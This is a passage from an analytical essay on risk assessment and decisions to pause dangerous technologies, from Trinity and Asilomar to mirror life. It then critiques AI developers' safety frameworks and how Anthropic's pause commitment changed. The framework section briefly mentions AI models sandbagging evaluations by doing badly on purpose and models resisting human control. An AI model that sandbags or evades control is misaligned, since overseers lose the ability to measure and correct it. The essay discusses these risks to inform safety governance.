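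Benjamin and his co-authors propose that developers add a margin for risks they don't yet know about or have underestimated. With a tenfold margin, a system with a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 would need a calculated risk of 1 in 100,000. The right margin seems to depend on how the system was developed. The Soviet Union developed its Soyuz and Molniya rockets in extreme haste, and their initial failure rate was about ten times what the known risks implied. For the American Atlas, which engineers developed under less pressure, the rate was about three times what they implied. The Delta rocket showed almost no gap, because its designers started from an older rocket, the Thor, which had failed in five of its first ten launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

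## Case histories: when assessment led to proceeding, pausing or giving up

NASA and the nuclear industry had already committed to their machines when they estimated the risks. In a few other cases, the people developing a technology asked whether to continue. An assessment can stop the work only if some possible finding would count as a reason to stop and somebody looks for it.

### Igniting the atmosphere

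In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work out how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the bomb could set off a nuclear reaction in the air. The bomb would get its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, but light nuclei can also release energy by fusing if they are hot enough, as they do in the Sun. If the bomb made nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, the energy they released might heat the surrounding air enough to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere.

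Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took a train across the country to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe checked the physics. He later told Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he had found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not rule out ignition, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024).

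Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a secret report. At each temperature, they compared the energy that nitrogen reactions would add with the energy that hot electrons would radiate away as X-rays. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so the energy escapes. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Without measurements, they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei reacted at about the highest rate their size would allow, and that every reaction released as much energy as the most energetic one.

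The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, called the safety factor, fell to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees, far hotter than any bomb then planned could make a large volume of air. The report still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions. The measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. Wiescher and Langanke also say that bombs heat the air to only a few million degrees.

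The report is dated August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, the first atomic bomb test. There are references to a 1943 version, and Bethe insisted that the matter was "absolutely clear" before the test. The physicists had certainly done calculations by then, but it is uncertain how closely these matched the 1946 report.

It is also uncertain whether anyone had set a limit. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023), she wrote that he would let the project proceed only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Horgan gives her figure as slightly less than one in three million, about nine times stricter. Bethe said Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities". Many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956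 memoir almost word for word, so the Nautilus article questions how much of the interview took place.

If Compton did set the higher limit, he was accepting about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people. He also had no good way to tell whether the bomb met that limit. The calculation gave a margin between losses and gains, not a probability, and the chance of a serious mistake in untested physics was surely greater than three in a million. Bethe told Horgan that in 1942 the same group thought an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, which turned out to be very difficult. That mistake erred on the side of caution, but the later one about Castle Bravo underestimated the bomb's yield.

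Bethe's public statements also became firmer. Time reported that after the war he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely". By the 1970s he was calling it impossible and had the Oak Ridge measurements to support him.

The assessment didn't change the decision to build the bomb, but it could have if the energy gains had exceeded the losses. A finding about Germany might also have stopped the work, since Compton and Oppenheimer continued largely because they feared a German bomb. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) notes that all five major powers in the war attempted to build one, but the American commitment was much bigger than any other country's. In late 1944 Allied investigators found that Germany was not close to succeeding. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but nearly everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered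 in May 1945, and the test went ahead in July. The war with Japan was a new reason to continue, but the argument that a rival would build the bomb anyway no longer applied.

### Recombinant DNA

Genetics provides the best case for continuing under safeguards. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents with DNA that could multiply in a common gut bacterium. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer the most worrying experiments until they had assessed the hazards, and as far as anyone knows, everyone complied.

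In February 1975 about 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and a group of journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They had almost no data for estimating the probability of an accident, so they ranked experiments by how much harm each might plausibly do and proposed stricter containment for each higher level. Some containment was physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and the rest was biological, using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. A few kinds of experiment remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these proposals into rules for its grant-holders in 1976.

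This method requires only a rough ranking of the dangers and a way of learning more while the precautions are still strict, so nobody has to estimate a probability under deep uncertainty. In the late 1970s, government scientists exposed mice to bacteria carrying DNA from a tumour virus, and found that the DNA in this form was far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax its rules, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. In 1982 the United States approved human insulin made by bacteria.

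If the mice had become infected easily, the NIH would have had a strong reason to keep or extend the restrictions. The researchers had therefore looked for a result that they knew could count against them. They had also stopped their work before they knew how risky it was. Both are uncommon in the history of dangerous technologies.

James Watson, one of the scientists who signed the 1974 letter, later thought the moratorium had been a mistake because it restricted useful research over dangers that proved imaginary. Other critics thought the scientists had been too lenient. Most of the people at Asilomar wanted to do the experiments, and the organisers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier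 experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a panel of local residents studied the question. The panel could have said no, which the public at large could not, but in 1977 it let the work proceed with extra safeguards.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why research such as recombinant DNA work is easier to control than a product already on sale. Governments pay for much of it and can withhold the money, and the researchers form a small, closely connected community that can argue about the danger in detail. The article also considers the possibility that the assessment was a ritual and the researchers were lucky. Fifty years of experiments in thousands of laboratories make luck an unlikely explanation for the safety of ordinary recombinant DNA work, but they don't show that anyone could have been sure in 1975 that it was safe.

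Berg doubted that others could easily repeat Asilomar. In 2008 he wrote that scientists at publicly funded institutions should agree early with the public on rules, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his team had made a version of H5N1 bird flu that spread easily between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin presented similar work shortly afterwards. The NIH had funded both studies, which aimed to find out how easily the virus might become a pandemic threat in nature. *Dangerous Science* (Rozell, 2020), which recounts the dispute that followed, gives estimates of H5N1's fatality rate among infected people that range from 1 to 60 per cent.

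In November 2011 a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals leave out the teams' methods. The leading influenza laboratories agreed in January 2012 to pause the research. In March the board reversed itself and recommended full publication, a change that critics attributed to pressure from scientists. New funding rules in 2013 required such research to address an important health question that no safer method could answer, but included no method for weighing the risks against the benefits.

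The second pause followed a series of accidents in 2014. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that it had exposed some of its staff to anthrax, and that one of its laboratories had contaminated a weak flu sample with a dangerous strain. Six vials of smallpox virus also turned up in storage at a Food and Drug Administration laboratory, although only two sites were supposed to hold the virus. In October the government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza more dangerous while it assessed their risks and benefits.

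Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm in Maryland, did the assessment for $1.1 million. The firm wrote a draft of more than 1,000 pages in eight months and completed the final version in 2016. It found that most of the research was no more dangerous than work on natural flu strains. But for a strain as deadly as the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, it estimated that laboratory accidents would start a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, and that each would kill up to 80 million people. If every such pandemic killed 80 million, that would average about 6,000 to 143,000 deaths a year.

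Even if everyone accepted that range, its two ends might call for different decisions. Gryphon also quantified the risk of accidents, partly quantified the risks of theft and terrorism, and described the benefits only in words, so a reader could not subtract the risks from the benefits. Critics told the advisory board that Gryphon had rushed the work, ignored existing data, missed some routes of infection and chosen units that made the danger hard to see. Some scientists thought the report must be balanced because neither side was fully satisfied. Rozell replies that the goal of science is truth and that a compromise between two positions may be false.

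The advisory board concluded in 2016 that some experiments should not go ahead because the danger outweighed the benefits, but it couldn't write a general rule for identifying them, so each doubtful experiment would need its own assessment. The board's definition of research of concern also appeared to leave out the kind of experiment that had started the argument. Baruch Fischhoff, who had earlier helped test Starr's theory of acceptable risk, helped plan an official meeting on this research. He said that anyone who expected to learn what the country should do by commissioning a risk-benefit analysis was deluding themselves.

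The Department of Health and Human Services issued a new review policy in December 2017, and the NIH started considering such projects again. In 2018 the government approved further work by both Fouchier and Kawaoka. Rozell writes that after six years the field was more or less back where it had started.

It is hard to say what finding could have stopped the research permanently. The government had not set an acceptable level of risk before it hired Gryphon, so there was no limit to compare the report's figures with. Experts also still disagreed about whether the experiments were useful at all, and a better estimate of accident risk would not have settled that.

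Routine reviews seldom stopped anything either. In a three-year sample of 74,000 biology manuscripts, one scientific publisher flagged 28 for security concerns and rejected none. Rozell thinks the more likely explanation is that researchers don't know how to recognise dangerous papers, though such papers may also be rare. A University of Wisconsin committee, for example, failed to flag Kawaoka's work on a virus resembling the 1918 strain, although biosecurity experts broadly agreed that it met the government's definition.

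After 2020 the argument became tied to the still-disputed question of whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory. The Biden administration published a broader policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025, the day before it did, President Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous research of this kind in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. It also paused such research elsewhere until the government wrote a stricter policy, due within 120 days. In July the NIH suspended dozens of projects, including tuberculosis studies that some researchers considered harmless. The deadline passed in September without a new policy.

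The order was formally a moratorium, but it would end only when the government finished its own paperwork, which laboratories could not influence. Accidents prompted the 2014 halt, and suspicion about the origin of a pandemic helped prompt the 2025 halt. The only large formal assessment, Gryphon's, came after the 2014 halt and before the research resumed.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but life uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody can make one yet, but some biologists hoped to, partly out of curiosity and partly because mirror molecules might make long-lasting drugs.

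In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science*, and in a technical report of about 300 pages, that immune systems might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium and that the organisms that normally keep bacteria in check might fail to control it. If it found enough food, it might spread and infect people, animals and plants, and there would be no reliable way to remove it. The group thought that making one would take at least ten years. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders refuse to pay for the attempt.

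Several members of the group were likely builders of mirror cells, so they had an interest in the opposite conclusion. One of them, Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had held a government grant to work towards a mirror cell, and gave up that line of research because of the assessment.

They did this without estimating the probability of catastrophe. They describe a credible way for the harm to happen and point out that nobody could reverse it. This argument resembles the narrow precaution that Taleb and his co-authors reserve for ruin. They also specify what would reopen the question, so they are proposing a moratorium, though perhaps a very long one.

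Giving up mirror bacteria sacrifices relatively little, because chemists can already make many mirror molecules without living mirror cells, and the group wanted that research to continue. Deciding where to stop is harder, since some tools for making useful mirror molecules would also help somebody build a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, who works on mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, warned in 2025 against restricting the wider field because of a distant danger. Scientists debated possible boundaries at conferences in Paris and Manchester that year, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on mirror organisms. The restraint was still voluntary, and it had not been tested because nobody could yet make a mirror organism.

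### The weather as a weapon

Between 1967 and 1972 American aircraft flew more than 2,600 missions over South-East Asia, seeding clouds with chemicals to prolong the monsoon and wash out North Vietnam's supply routes. After newspapers exposed the programme, military officials told senators that it might have increased rainfall by up to 30 per cent in limited areas, but they couldn't verify this.

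The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Environmental Modification Convention, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1976. It came into force in 1978. The convention bans hostile uses of environmental modification techniques that would have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" on another party to it. It doesn't ban research, and countries can still seed clouds for their own farmers.

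No party is known to have used the weather as a weapon since, but this is weak evidence for Cremer and Kemp's view that the treaty was a success. The two governments had little to lose, because their armies had better weapons. They also acted after a political scandal, and no risk assessment was clearly decisive. The ban has not been properly tested, because nobody has discovered an easy way to steer storms.

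### Bill Joy's call for abandonment

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, is one of the few people in the technology industry who have argued for giving up whole fields of research. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, concerned genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules. Building nuclear weapons takes rare materials and huge factories, but Joy feared that small groups would be able to use these new technologies with little more than knowledge, and that the results could copy themselves. An engineered germ or a swarm of tiny machines might then spread beyond anyone's control. He concluded that people should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge, which he called relinquishment.

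The inventor Ray Kurzweil shared many of Joy's expectations about technology but rejected the broad ban Joy proposed. He thought that only a totalitarian state could enforce it, and that the least responsible people would continue the research in secret. He preferred to ban specific, especially dangerous things, such as machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how people use information technology, criticised both men for predicting the future from technology alone. They argued that institutions, markets and public opposition change what people build, as they had with nuclear power.

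The physicist Freeman Dyson complained that Joy had overlooked biologists' record of regulating themselves, including at Asilomar. The criticism is fair, but that record supports containment and selective bans better than it supports going ahead freely. Kurzweil also concedes much to Joy by accepting that some machines are too dangerous to build.

Nanotechnology later took something like the narrower course. In 2004 Eric Drexler, who had popularised the fear of self-copying machines, and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing would not need such machines, so developers would give up nothing by leaving them out. As with mirror life, the dangerous part of the technology was much easier to abandon once it was separated from the useful part.

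Joy's best precedent was biological weapons. President Richard Nixon ordered a review of the American programme in 1969. It found that the weapons were unpredictable and added little for a country that already had nuclear ones, while they might give poorer enemies a cheap way to kill millions. In November Nixon renounced them, before any treaty required it. The review led a government to give up weapons it already had, but it could have gone the other way if they had seemed more useful.

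The Biological Weapons Convention that followed came into force in 1975 without any inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, as President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Kurzweil's fear about secret research was justified in this case. The American decision may still have been right, because a matching programme would have added another source of accidents without doing much to deter the Soviet one.

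### What the record leaves out

The problem that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the collider safety argument also affects this history, because nobody is left to report a case in which the worst happened. If a hundred worlds each took a gamble with a 1 in 3 chance of extinction, about 67 would survive, and historians on all of them could write that the people who worried were wrong. Their records would look the same if the gamble had been safe. Our survival after the Trinity test is therefore poor evidence that the physicists were right to go ahead. The Oak Ridge measurements are good evidence because they could have come out differently without killing everyone who might read them.

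The problem is smaller for disasters that leave survivors. If recombinant bacteria had killed a thousand people in 1980, historians would have written about it. We can learn from the history of technology how often people misjudge recoverable harm, but we can learn about misjudgments of irrecoverable harm only if the two kinds of mistake have similar causes.

People who think that technology can't be stopped are unlikely to remember abandoned projects, which tend to disappear from view. From the late 1950s the American government spent nearly twenty years on plans to dig harbours and release natural gas with nuclear explosions, and carried out 27 tests before giving up. It also worked for about fifteen years on a nuclear-powered aircraft, which President Kennedy cancelled in 1961. Both projects were of doubtful use and raised worries about radiation.

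A technology that people abandoned because it was difficult can return once it becomes easier. Ord describes how the American, British and Soviet teams gave up on centrifuges for enriching uranium during the Second World War because they couldn't get them to work. Small groups later succeeded with fairly minor changes, and the centrifuges turned out to be about 50 times as efficient as the other methods.

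Successful caution is also hard to recognise. If nobody makes a mirror bacterium, nobody will learn whether it would have been deadly, and people may eventually call the alarm foolish. Watson could regret the moratorium on recombinant DNA because scientists later did the experiments and found them safe.

### What the stopped cases have in common

| Case | Expected benefit to the builders | Possible builders at the time | Did they agree to stop? | Outcome |
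|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Very high | Five powers tried, but only one was close | No | Built |
| Recombinant DNA | High | Many laboratories | Yes, for a limited time | Paused, then resumed |
| Dangerous flu research | Disputed | A small number of laboratories | In 2012 only | Paused and resumed, then paused again |
| Biological weapons | Low for nuclear powers | Several governments | On paper | America stopped, the Soviet Union cheated |
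| Weather weapons | Low | A few governments | Yes | Banned by treaty |
| Mirror life | Low, apart from mirror molecules | A few laboratories, none of them close | Mostly | Not attempted so far |

The clearest similarity among the three lasting attempts to stop is that the expected benefit of going ahead was low, as Sandberg's survey of bans would suggest. Having few builders was not enough to stop development, because the United States was the only country close to an atomic bomb in 1945 and went ahead. Agreement may matter less than it seems to, since it is easier to agree to give up something that nobody wants much. Six cases, chosen because they are well known, are not enough to tell how much each of these causes mattered.

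The physicist Leo Szilard had realised that fission might make a bomb possible. In 1939, when the expected benefit was high, he asked Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to agree to keep their results secret. Joliot-Curie's team published in March and April, and that one refusal was enough to make everyone else's silence useless. By the end of April the German authorities had held a secret meeting on fission, and a military project followed.

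Agreement is also harder to reach when people disagree about how bad the danger is. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, which introduces a study of the bomb's history, gives this as one reason governments built nuclear weapons and kept them. Many scientists and politicians wanted international control of atomic energy, but President Truman was only half persuaded. The scientists who opposed mirror life were in a better position, because many of the experts who might have built it had signed the same account of the danger.

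Advanced AI is closer to the atomic bomb than to mirror life in that its developers expect enormous benefits and disagree about the danger. They are therefore unlikely to give it up voluntarily for good, whatever an assessment finds. A moratorium may be less difficult, because the biologists of 1974 stopped even though they also expected great benefits. But they were stopping only for months, they trusted one another to comply, and they had some idea of what they needed to find out before resuming.

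## What AI developers' safety frameworks promise and omit

AI developers have tried to write their safety rules in advance, unlike the biologists of 1974, who stopped their experiments before working out theirs. The developers' safety frameworks link a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks are the closest developers have come to publishing a full case for continuing their work.

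### How a framework works

A framework starts with capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model dangerous without extra protection. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model reaches one threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

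The developer then runs evaluations, which test whether a model has reached a threshold. Testers might ask it questions that beginners usually can't answer, or compare how far beginners get in a laboratory with and without its help. A model that reaches the threshold needs certain safeguards. For this threshold, Anthropic uses classifiers (separate programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content), restrictions on who can bypass them, and security against theft of the model. The last part is a rule for what to do if the safeguards aren't ready.

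OpenAI's version of April 2025 covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development too. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and promised that if a model reached that level, it would halt further development until it had.

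Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also covers harmful manipulation and models that resist human control. Its tests have lower alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. An internal committee must then approve the argument that the model is safe enough to release.

### The texts and the five premises

The developers address the first premise, that assessors have identified the important hazards, with their lists of thresholds. Anthropic's list has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although both of the others do. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) examines six catastrophic risks. Developers typically test for three of them: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. Testing a single model can reveal little about the other three (gradual loss of control, environmental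 damage and geopolitical conflict), because they depend on how companies and governments use many models.

The second premise requires estimates of probability and severity, but an evaluation measures a capability, which is a hazard. To estimate the risk, an assessor also needs to know how many people want to make a weapon, how often the safeguards fail and how many people an attack would kill. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Its policy requires them to analyse the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, but doesn't require them to give a probability.

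None of the three frameworks sets a numerical limit on risk. The third premise would need one if its limit were a probability. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say how unlikely such harm must be. The companies also decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision, then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors.

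Anthropic comes closest to addressing the fifth premise, since it must explain in its reports whether the benefits justify the risks. But its policy doesn't require a comparison with a slower schedule.

### How the promise to stop changed

The fourth premise includes a promise to stop if safeguards fall short. Anthropic's promise has changed a good deal:

| Version | When Anthropic must stop | What a rival's behaviour can change |
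|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever its models outgrow the safeguards it can provide | It may loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state, after consulting governments |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Whenever neither the required safeguards nor equivalent temporary ones can keep the risk acceptable | It may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without them, but must acknowledge the overall danger |
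| 3.0 to 3.4 (from February 2026) | Only if it has a clear lead, or if all relevant rivals have strong safeguards | It has no duty to delay if a close rival is careless |

Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a British research centre. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still committed the company not to train or deploy dangerous models unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

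Anthropic had already relaxed some of the details. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below. On 14 May it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that its third level of security had to stop. Anthropic explained that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. That may be right, but the company changed the standard only eight days before it had to meet it for the first time.

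Version 3.0 went much further, leaving only two duties to delay, both limited to models that pass the threshold for automating AI research. The first applies only if there is also "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. If Anthropic were a month ahead of a rival with weak safeguards, neither duty would apply, and Anthropic could continue even if it believed its own model was dangerous. It would have to admit the danger in its Risk Report, explain how the rival affects the decision, and get approval from the board and the Trust.

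Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and the current text says it would "strongly consider" doing so. But any company is free to pause, and the earlier versions were more valuable because they said when Anthropic would be required to pause.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are usually available by the time such a study ends. The second reason was that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the federal government had done little about safety.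 The third was that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would determine the pace of development. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

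In *responsible scaling policy v3*, an online discussion, one critic called Anthropic's move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and said the company could have made its promise conditional from the start if that was what it meant. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, included the abandoned promise in a list of reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei replied by listing decisions that had lost the company money or time.

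The argument about rivals is serious, but the ambiguity of the tests is a much weaker reason for giving up a promise to stop. If Anthropic can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, it hasn't established the second premise. In the biological case, it responded cautiously by applying the stricter safeguards anyway.

Anthropic's own account also provides evidence for keeping binding rules. Anthropic says the old policy pushed its staff to build better classifiers, because they couldn't launch certain models without them. The public goals in the new policy's Frontier Safety Roadmap are "not hard commitments", so the company can miss one and still launch.

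### What the others may do if a rival goes ahead

OpenAI's framework contains a similar exception. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned in the February 2025 version of its framework that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other developers did.

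These clauses rely on marginal risk, meaning the risk one company adds to a danger that exists anyway. Suppose five companies each run an independent 3 per cent risk of catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14 per cent. If one company drops out, the total is still about 11 per cent, so each can say that its own contribution is small. All five may then continue under a total risk that none of them would defend. Requiring a company to announce that it is using this argument is an improvement on letting it do so silently, but it doesn't reduce the total risk.

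### Campos's comparison with ordinary risk management

In October 2023, Siméon Campos, founder of the French AI risk management organisation SaferAI, compared the first policies of this kind with the international standard ISO 31000. Under the standard, an organisation should first specify how much risk it will take and then assess the risks. Anthropic instead began with dangerous capabilities. The company wrote that models at its third safety level were "unlikely" to be able to survive on their own outside its control. Campos pointed out that this could mean 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, so nobody could later say whether the company had been wrong or unlucky.

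He made the same complaint about a proposed biological-weapons threshold, which a model would reach if it could make most life-science graduates as capable as specialists. Without a limit on the probability of an attack, he couldn't see why helping most graduates was unacceptable but helping a tenth of them might be acceptable.

Campos also objected that the policies had no systematic way to search for new hazards. He called exceptions that let a company race ahead because its rivals are worse "white knight clauses", and argued that every company thinks it is the good one. Anthropic had only a weak form of the clause in 2023, but the later versions show that he was right to worry about it.

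Some of his other arguments are less convincing. He thought engineers could show that a nuclear plant's risk of a large catastrophe was below 1 in 100,000, but the accident record can't confirm a figure that low. He also conceded that risk experts in other industries consider ISO 31000 weak. A company could follow every step of the standard and still get the answer wrong.

Defenders replied that voluntary policies would make stronger regulation easier to pass later. They have been partly right. California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but Anthropic has weakened the most important promise in its own framework.

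### Collman, Rogero and Brewer on missing estimates

Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025) reviewed five frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence to be disastrous. They found that none stated how much residual risk the company would accept or included a process for estimating probabilities before and after safeguards.

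They also objected to treating evaluations as a complete measure of what a model can do. A test gives only a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to get results from it. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1 attempt out of 10, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but a user who tries 20 times has an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. Models may also sandbag, which means doing badly on purpose.

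Anthropic's own record provides some evidence for this. In October 2024 the company admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

Anthropic had promised to make a "compelling case" that it wasn't ignoring any substantial threat. Yet it left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it didn't understand the danger well enough. Collman and his co-authors argue that poor understanding of a danger is no reason to leave it out of the total risk.

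They also criticise Anthropic for dropping a promise to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. The promise mattered because a company that would run out of money during a pause is unlikely to start one. The revised policy kept a narrower promise to prepare internal procedures for pausing training.

Developers have since replaced all three of the main texts they criticised:

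- Google DeepMind added its threshold for harmful manipulation and began to require safety reviews for some large-scale internal uses of its models.
- OpenAI dropped a rule that had let it keep developing models it still rated as high-risk after safeguards. But it also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk.
- Anthropic now has to discuss residual risk, and has a threshold for misaligned AI systems, meaning ones that pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

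AI developers' safety frameworks still omit the probability of catastrophic failure. Collman and colleagues cite NASA as a mature organisation that publishes its estimates of this probability and the levels that would make it stop. NASA is an awkward example because its managers once badly underestimated the risk of losing a Shuttle. Publishing an estimate helps only if people can challenge it, as Feynman challenged the managers' figure.

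### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute, which also organised the call to prohibit superintelligence, had independent experts grade AI companies in July and December 2025. The experts used more than 30 indicators on topics such as risk assessment, current harms and plans for controlling very capable AI. SaferAI graded only the companies' safety frameworks, on how well each one identified, analysed, reduced and governed risks.

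| Company | Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | SaferAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C | 20% |
| Meta | D | D | 22% |
| xAI | D | D | 18% |

The Institute gave no company more than a D in either report for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. Four SaferAI researchers, including Campos, later published a fuller method with 65 criteria and applied it to twelve companies' frameworks, which scored between 8 and 35 per cent. They calculated that a company could reach 52 per cent just by copying the best practices already in the other companies' frameworks.

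The grades don't independently confirm Campos's criticism, because his organisation chose criteria that reflect it. Anthropic also received its 35 per cent before it rewrote its policy, when the policy still contained the pledge to pause. The rewritten policy would lose points for its weaker promise but might regain some for its new reporting rules.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of one of Anthropic's Risk Reports but did not score it. METR saw an unredacted version and a good deal of other private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold for automated research.

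One way to cross that threshold is for AI to double the pace of progress. Anthropic's public report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

### The defence of thresholds

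If nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, a framework that required such an estimate would depend on guesses. Testing for a capability is easier, and outsiders with access can repeat the test. The scientists at Asilomar also worked without probability estimates.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise in which companies first decide what risk is acceptable, use that to help set their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for everyday decisions. This would give a company a reason for where it sets a threshold, which Campos found missing, without forcing it to recalculate the probability of catastrophe before every release.

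Published rules also let outsiders catch a company breaking or changing them. Anthropic records every revision of its policy, so readers can trace what happened to the pledge. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one goal three months early by building an automated system to find weaknesses in its biological safeguards and comparing that system with the people it pays to look for them. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, but it described the goal precisely enough for others to question the claim.

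Anthropic could remove private information from METR's review. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, acknowledged in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that heavy redaction made METR's work harder to check, but said that the missing details could help other developers go faster. The policy requires a full outside review only if Anthropic decides both that a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and that the published report omits important information, or if the Trust asks for one.

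### Attempts to calculate AI risk

A few researchers have tried to supply the missing numbers. The first step is to describe how the harm would happen. Chin breaks each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence. In one example, a model has the knowledge to help make a biological weapon, somebody releases a pathogen, and many people die. This breakdown gives developers several points at which to intervene, but it doesn't estimate how likely the harm is.

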